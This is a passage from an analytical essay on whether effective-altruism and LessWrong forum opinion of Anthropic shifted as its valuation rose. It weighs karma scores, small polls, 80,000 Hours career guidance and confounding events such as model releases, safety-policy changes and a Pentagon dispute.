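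| Early September 2025 | Remmelt Ellen on "moderate accelerationists" (EA Forum) | Very critical | – | 4 | Undated | $183 billion (announced 2 September) |
| 3 November 2025 | Carlsmith (EA Forum) | Sympathetic | 137 | 14 | 9 September 2026 (karma only) | $183 billion |
| Late 2025 | Mikhail Samin on governance (both forums) | Very critical | – | – | – | $183 billion |
| December 2025 | Kaufman (EA Forum) | Neutral | 185 | 37 | 5 April 2026 | $183 billion |
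| December 2025 | jenn on the funding conversation (EA Forum) | Worried about the money, not the company | 211 | 53 | Mid-March 2026 | $183 billion |
| April 2026 | Sophie on the coming listing (EA Forum) | Neutral | – | – | – | $380 billion |
| 19 November 2026 | Jacobine (LessWrong) | Uneasy | 6 | 0 | 19 November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion (press estimate) |

The drop in score from 314 for burner2's critical post to 6 for Jacobine's does not show that members became much less unhappy with Anthropic while its value rose about 24-fold. Jacobine only shared a newspaper article, and the count dates from the day of posting, whereas burner2's post had collected votes for almost a year. LessWrong had also filed Jacobine's post as a personal blog post, a category it shows less prominently than front-page posts.

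Scores also keep changing after commenting has slowed. burner2's post had 283 karma when it had 88 comments, and 314 when it had 89. A 30-point difference between two threads may therefore exist only because one score was checked later.

The table is better evidence of a change in subject than of a change in opinion. Its two highest-scoring threads after March 2025 are about how Anthropic's money would affect other people's donations and the movement. Neither is mainly about whether Anthropic is a good company, so their scores are weak evidence of what readers thought of it.

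The worry about investors also came early. In the March 2024 poll thread, one commenter wrote that Anthropic was telling investors its products were powerful while telling safety researchers it was being responsible, and that the two messages were "naturally in tension". Another, who was "currently not thrilled that Anthropic exists", wrote that if the company saw behavior in a new model that might be dangerous, stopping would hurt its investors and probably reduce its later funding, and that the less certain the danger, the harder it would be to justify stopping. Samin made much the same argument about fundraising more than a year later, when Anthropic's valuation was ten times as high.

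### What does a karma score measure?

An upvote on a post doesn't show what the voter thinks of Anthropic. An Anthropic employee commented on burner2's post that the quotes in WIRED, taken in isolation, gave a "pretty misleading picture" of the company. The employee also thought that Anthropic was far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company, and that journalists can make nearly anyone look bad by searching for their worst remarks. Someone with these views could upvote the post and still think well of Anthropic.

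A single score also can't separate at least two parts of opinion about Anthropic: trust in its leaders and support for the company. A LessWrong commenter said it was fairly common to meet people who believed that Anthropic's leaders were misleading their safety-minded staff and also that the company was "strongly net positive". If more people came to hold both views, trust in Amodei would fall, but support for working at Anthropic might not.

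A karma score also doesn't show how many people voted. A reader of *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss* noticed that its 53 karma came from only 13 votes, an average of about four points each. At that rate, 314 karma would take fewer than 80 upvotes if nobody downvoted, or 157 at two points each. Either way, the voters are a small group who chose to open a thread about Anthropic, and established users' votes count for more.

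The threads also leave out people who never post, and people who gave up on Anthropic or the forums and stopped reading. A few threads can't correct for that, especially when the scores of the most critical ones are unknown.

### What do the polls say?

The LessWrong poll came close to the right question. One statement was that Anthropic's effect on the world, compared with a world without it, had been "net positive in expectation". Others were about whether the release of Claude 3 had increased AI risk, and whether there was a better than 10% chance Anthropic would some day pause development for at least a year because of its safety tests. Readers could agree or disagree under their own usernames, and could add statements.

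No totals for these votes were found, but a commenter who thought releasing Claude 3 had been fine said that this view got many agreeing votes and that the statement about increased risk got a lot of disagreement. Another commenter agreed about Claude 3 but thought Anthropic had done great harm by driving an arms race. So even in 2024, people's opinions of a model did not reliably indicate what they thought of the company.

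There is no sign that anybody put the "net positive" statement to LessWrong again in late 2026, which would have been a simple test of whether opinion had soured. The voters would still have been self-selected, but the question would have been the same.

The EA Forum poll in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) is better documented. It opened on 9 August 2025, twenty days after Amodei posted the memo. Voters placed themselves on a scale of eleven positions, from accepting work on more capable models at a less safe lab to thinking that people should only work on, or donate to, pausing AI. By Denkenberger's count, 67% to 74% of the 27 voters (18 to 20 people) thought it was acceptable to work at an AI lab in some role. About half of them accepted work on making models more capable, and the rest accepted only safety work. Roughly a quarter of the voters appeared to think it was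 wrong even to invest in AI companies.

A second question, about policy, drew 39 votes. About 26% wanted to pause AI now in some form, and another 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Only 5% wanted to speed up AI at a safer American lab. Members were much more willing to consider jobs at the labs acceptable than to support what the labs were doing. Denkenberger warned that the wording may explain some of this gap, because the first question asked what is permissible and the second asked what would be best.

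The poll distinguished between "safer" and "less safe" labs but didn't name Anthropic, and there was no earlier round to compare it with. It had only 27 voters, and Denkenberger acknowledged that they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, support for lab work would have had to fall from 70% to about 45% in a second poll of the same size before chance became an unlikely explanation.

A larger survey in February 2026 covered people who lead or shape work on existential risk. The 59 who let the organizers publish their answers gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The organizers also asked which kinds of work needed more resources, but none of the published questions covered Anthropic. Searches found no survey about the company with a representative sample of either forum, let alone a repeated one.

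### Did career advisers change their minds?

Career advice should be a steadier sign of opinion than votes, because advisers have to give reasons and live with the results. In 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, and it declined to say which of them people should join. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, told the EA Forum that events since the first version had made the organization more concerned about working at such companies, and its new verdict was "it's complicated".

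Those events mostly involved OpenAI. The full guide, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), describes the failed attempt to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's efforts to loosen its nonprofit's control, and the resignations of senior safety staff. It lists no similar concerns about Anthropic, which it notes received the highest overall score from AI Lab Watch, a site that compared the companies' conduct on safety.

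The guide does treat money as a danger, warning that all the leading companies face the same "huge commercial pressure", which will make them behave more alike. It advises readers to avoid most jobs outside safety and security unless they trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

In September 2026 the verdict in the 80,000 Hours guide was still "it's complicated", although Anthropic's valuation had risen more than fiftyfold since the guide's 2024 update. This is only weak evidence that the advisers' opinion had held steady, because they had not substantially revised the guide since then. They had looked at it again, though, since it now linked to Carlsmith's November 2025 essay. 80,000 Hours also discloses an indirect tie to Anthropic through its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which Daniela Amodei's husband co-founded.

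Job listings show a similar pattern. In mid-2024, 80,000 Hours cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety roles. A forum member who wanted it to drop OpenAI altogether also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, but thought the case for that was "somewhat less clear". The person who ran the job board replied that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. In July 2026 the *Opportunities Board* on effective altruism's main website still advertised a job enforcing Anthropic's rules on violence and extremism, and labelled it as having a direct high impact on an important cause. That label goes further than a listing alone, but it applies to one safety job, not the whole company.

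### What else could have changed opinion?

Even a good series of polls would leave the cause of any change in doubt, because much else happened as the price rose:

- **Model releases.** Claude 3 persuaded some members that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities.
- **Safety commitments.** The company removed or narrowed parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and May 2025.
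- **Lobbying.** Its positions on bills in California and New York annoyed people who wanted strict regulation.
- **OpenAI's conduct.** The turmoil there made Anthropic look better by comparison, but also gave members a reason to distrust any lab's promises.
- **The Pentagon dispute.** Anthropic's refusal to back down gave members a reason to trust it more.

In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion, fell out with the Pentagon and published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If forum members' opinion of the company had changed in March, the timing alone would not have shown which of these events was the cause.

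Investors' money may also have affected opinion indirectly, by contributing to the other causes. Suppose it paid to train a new model that lowered a member's trust in Anthropic. The investment explains none of that fall if Anthropic would have released the model anyway, but otherwise it explains all of it, even if the member never thought about investors. Asking members how they feel can't settle this, because the answer depends on what Anthropic would have done with less money.

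Alarm on the forums could also rise with the valuation even if nobody there cared who owned the shares. A more capable model attracts customers, which raises the valuation, and it also alarms people who fear capable models.

Finally, a higher valuation could both increase and reduce criticism of Anthropic on the forums. It may convince some members that Anthropic has become an ordinary company chasing growth, and give others who hope for grants from its staff a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. If the two effects were about equally strong, the valuation would seem to have made no difference.
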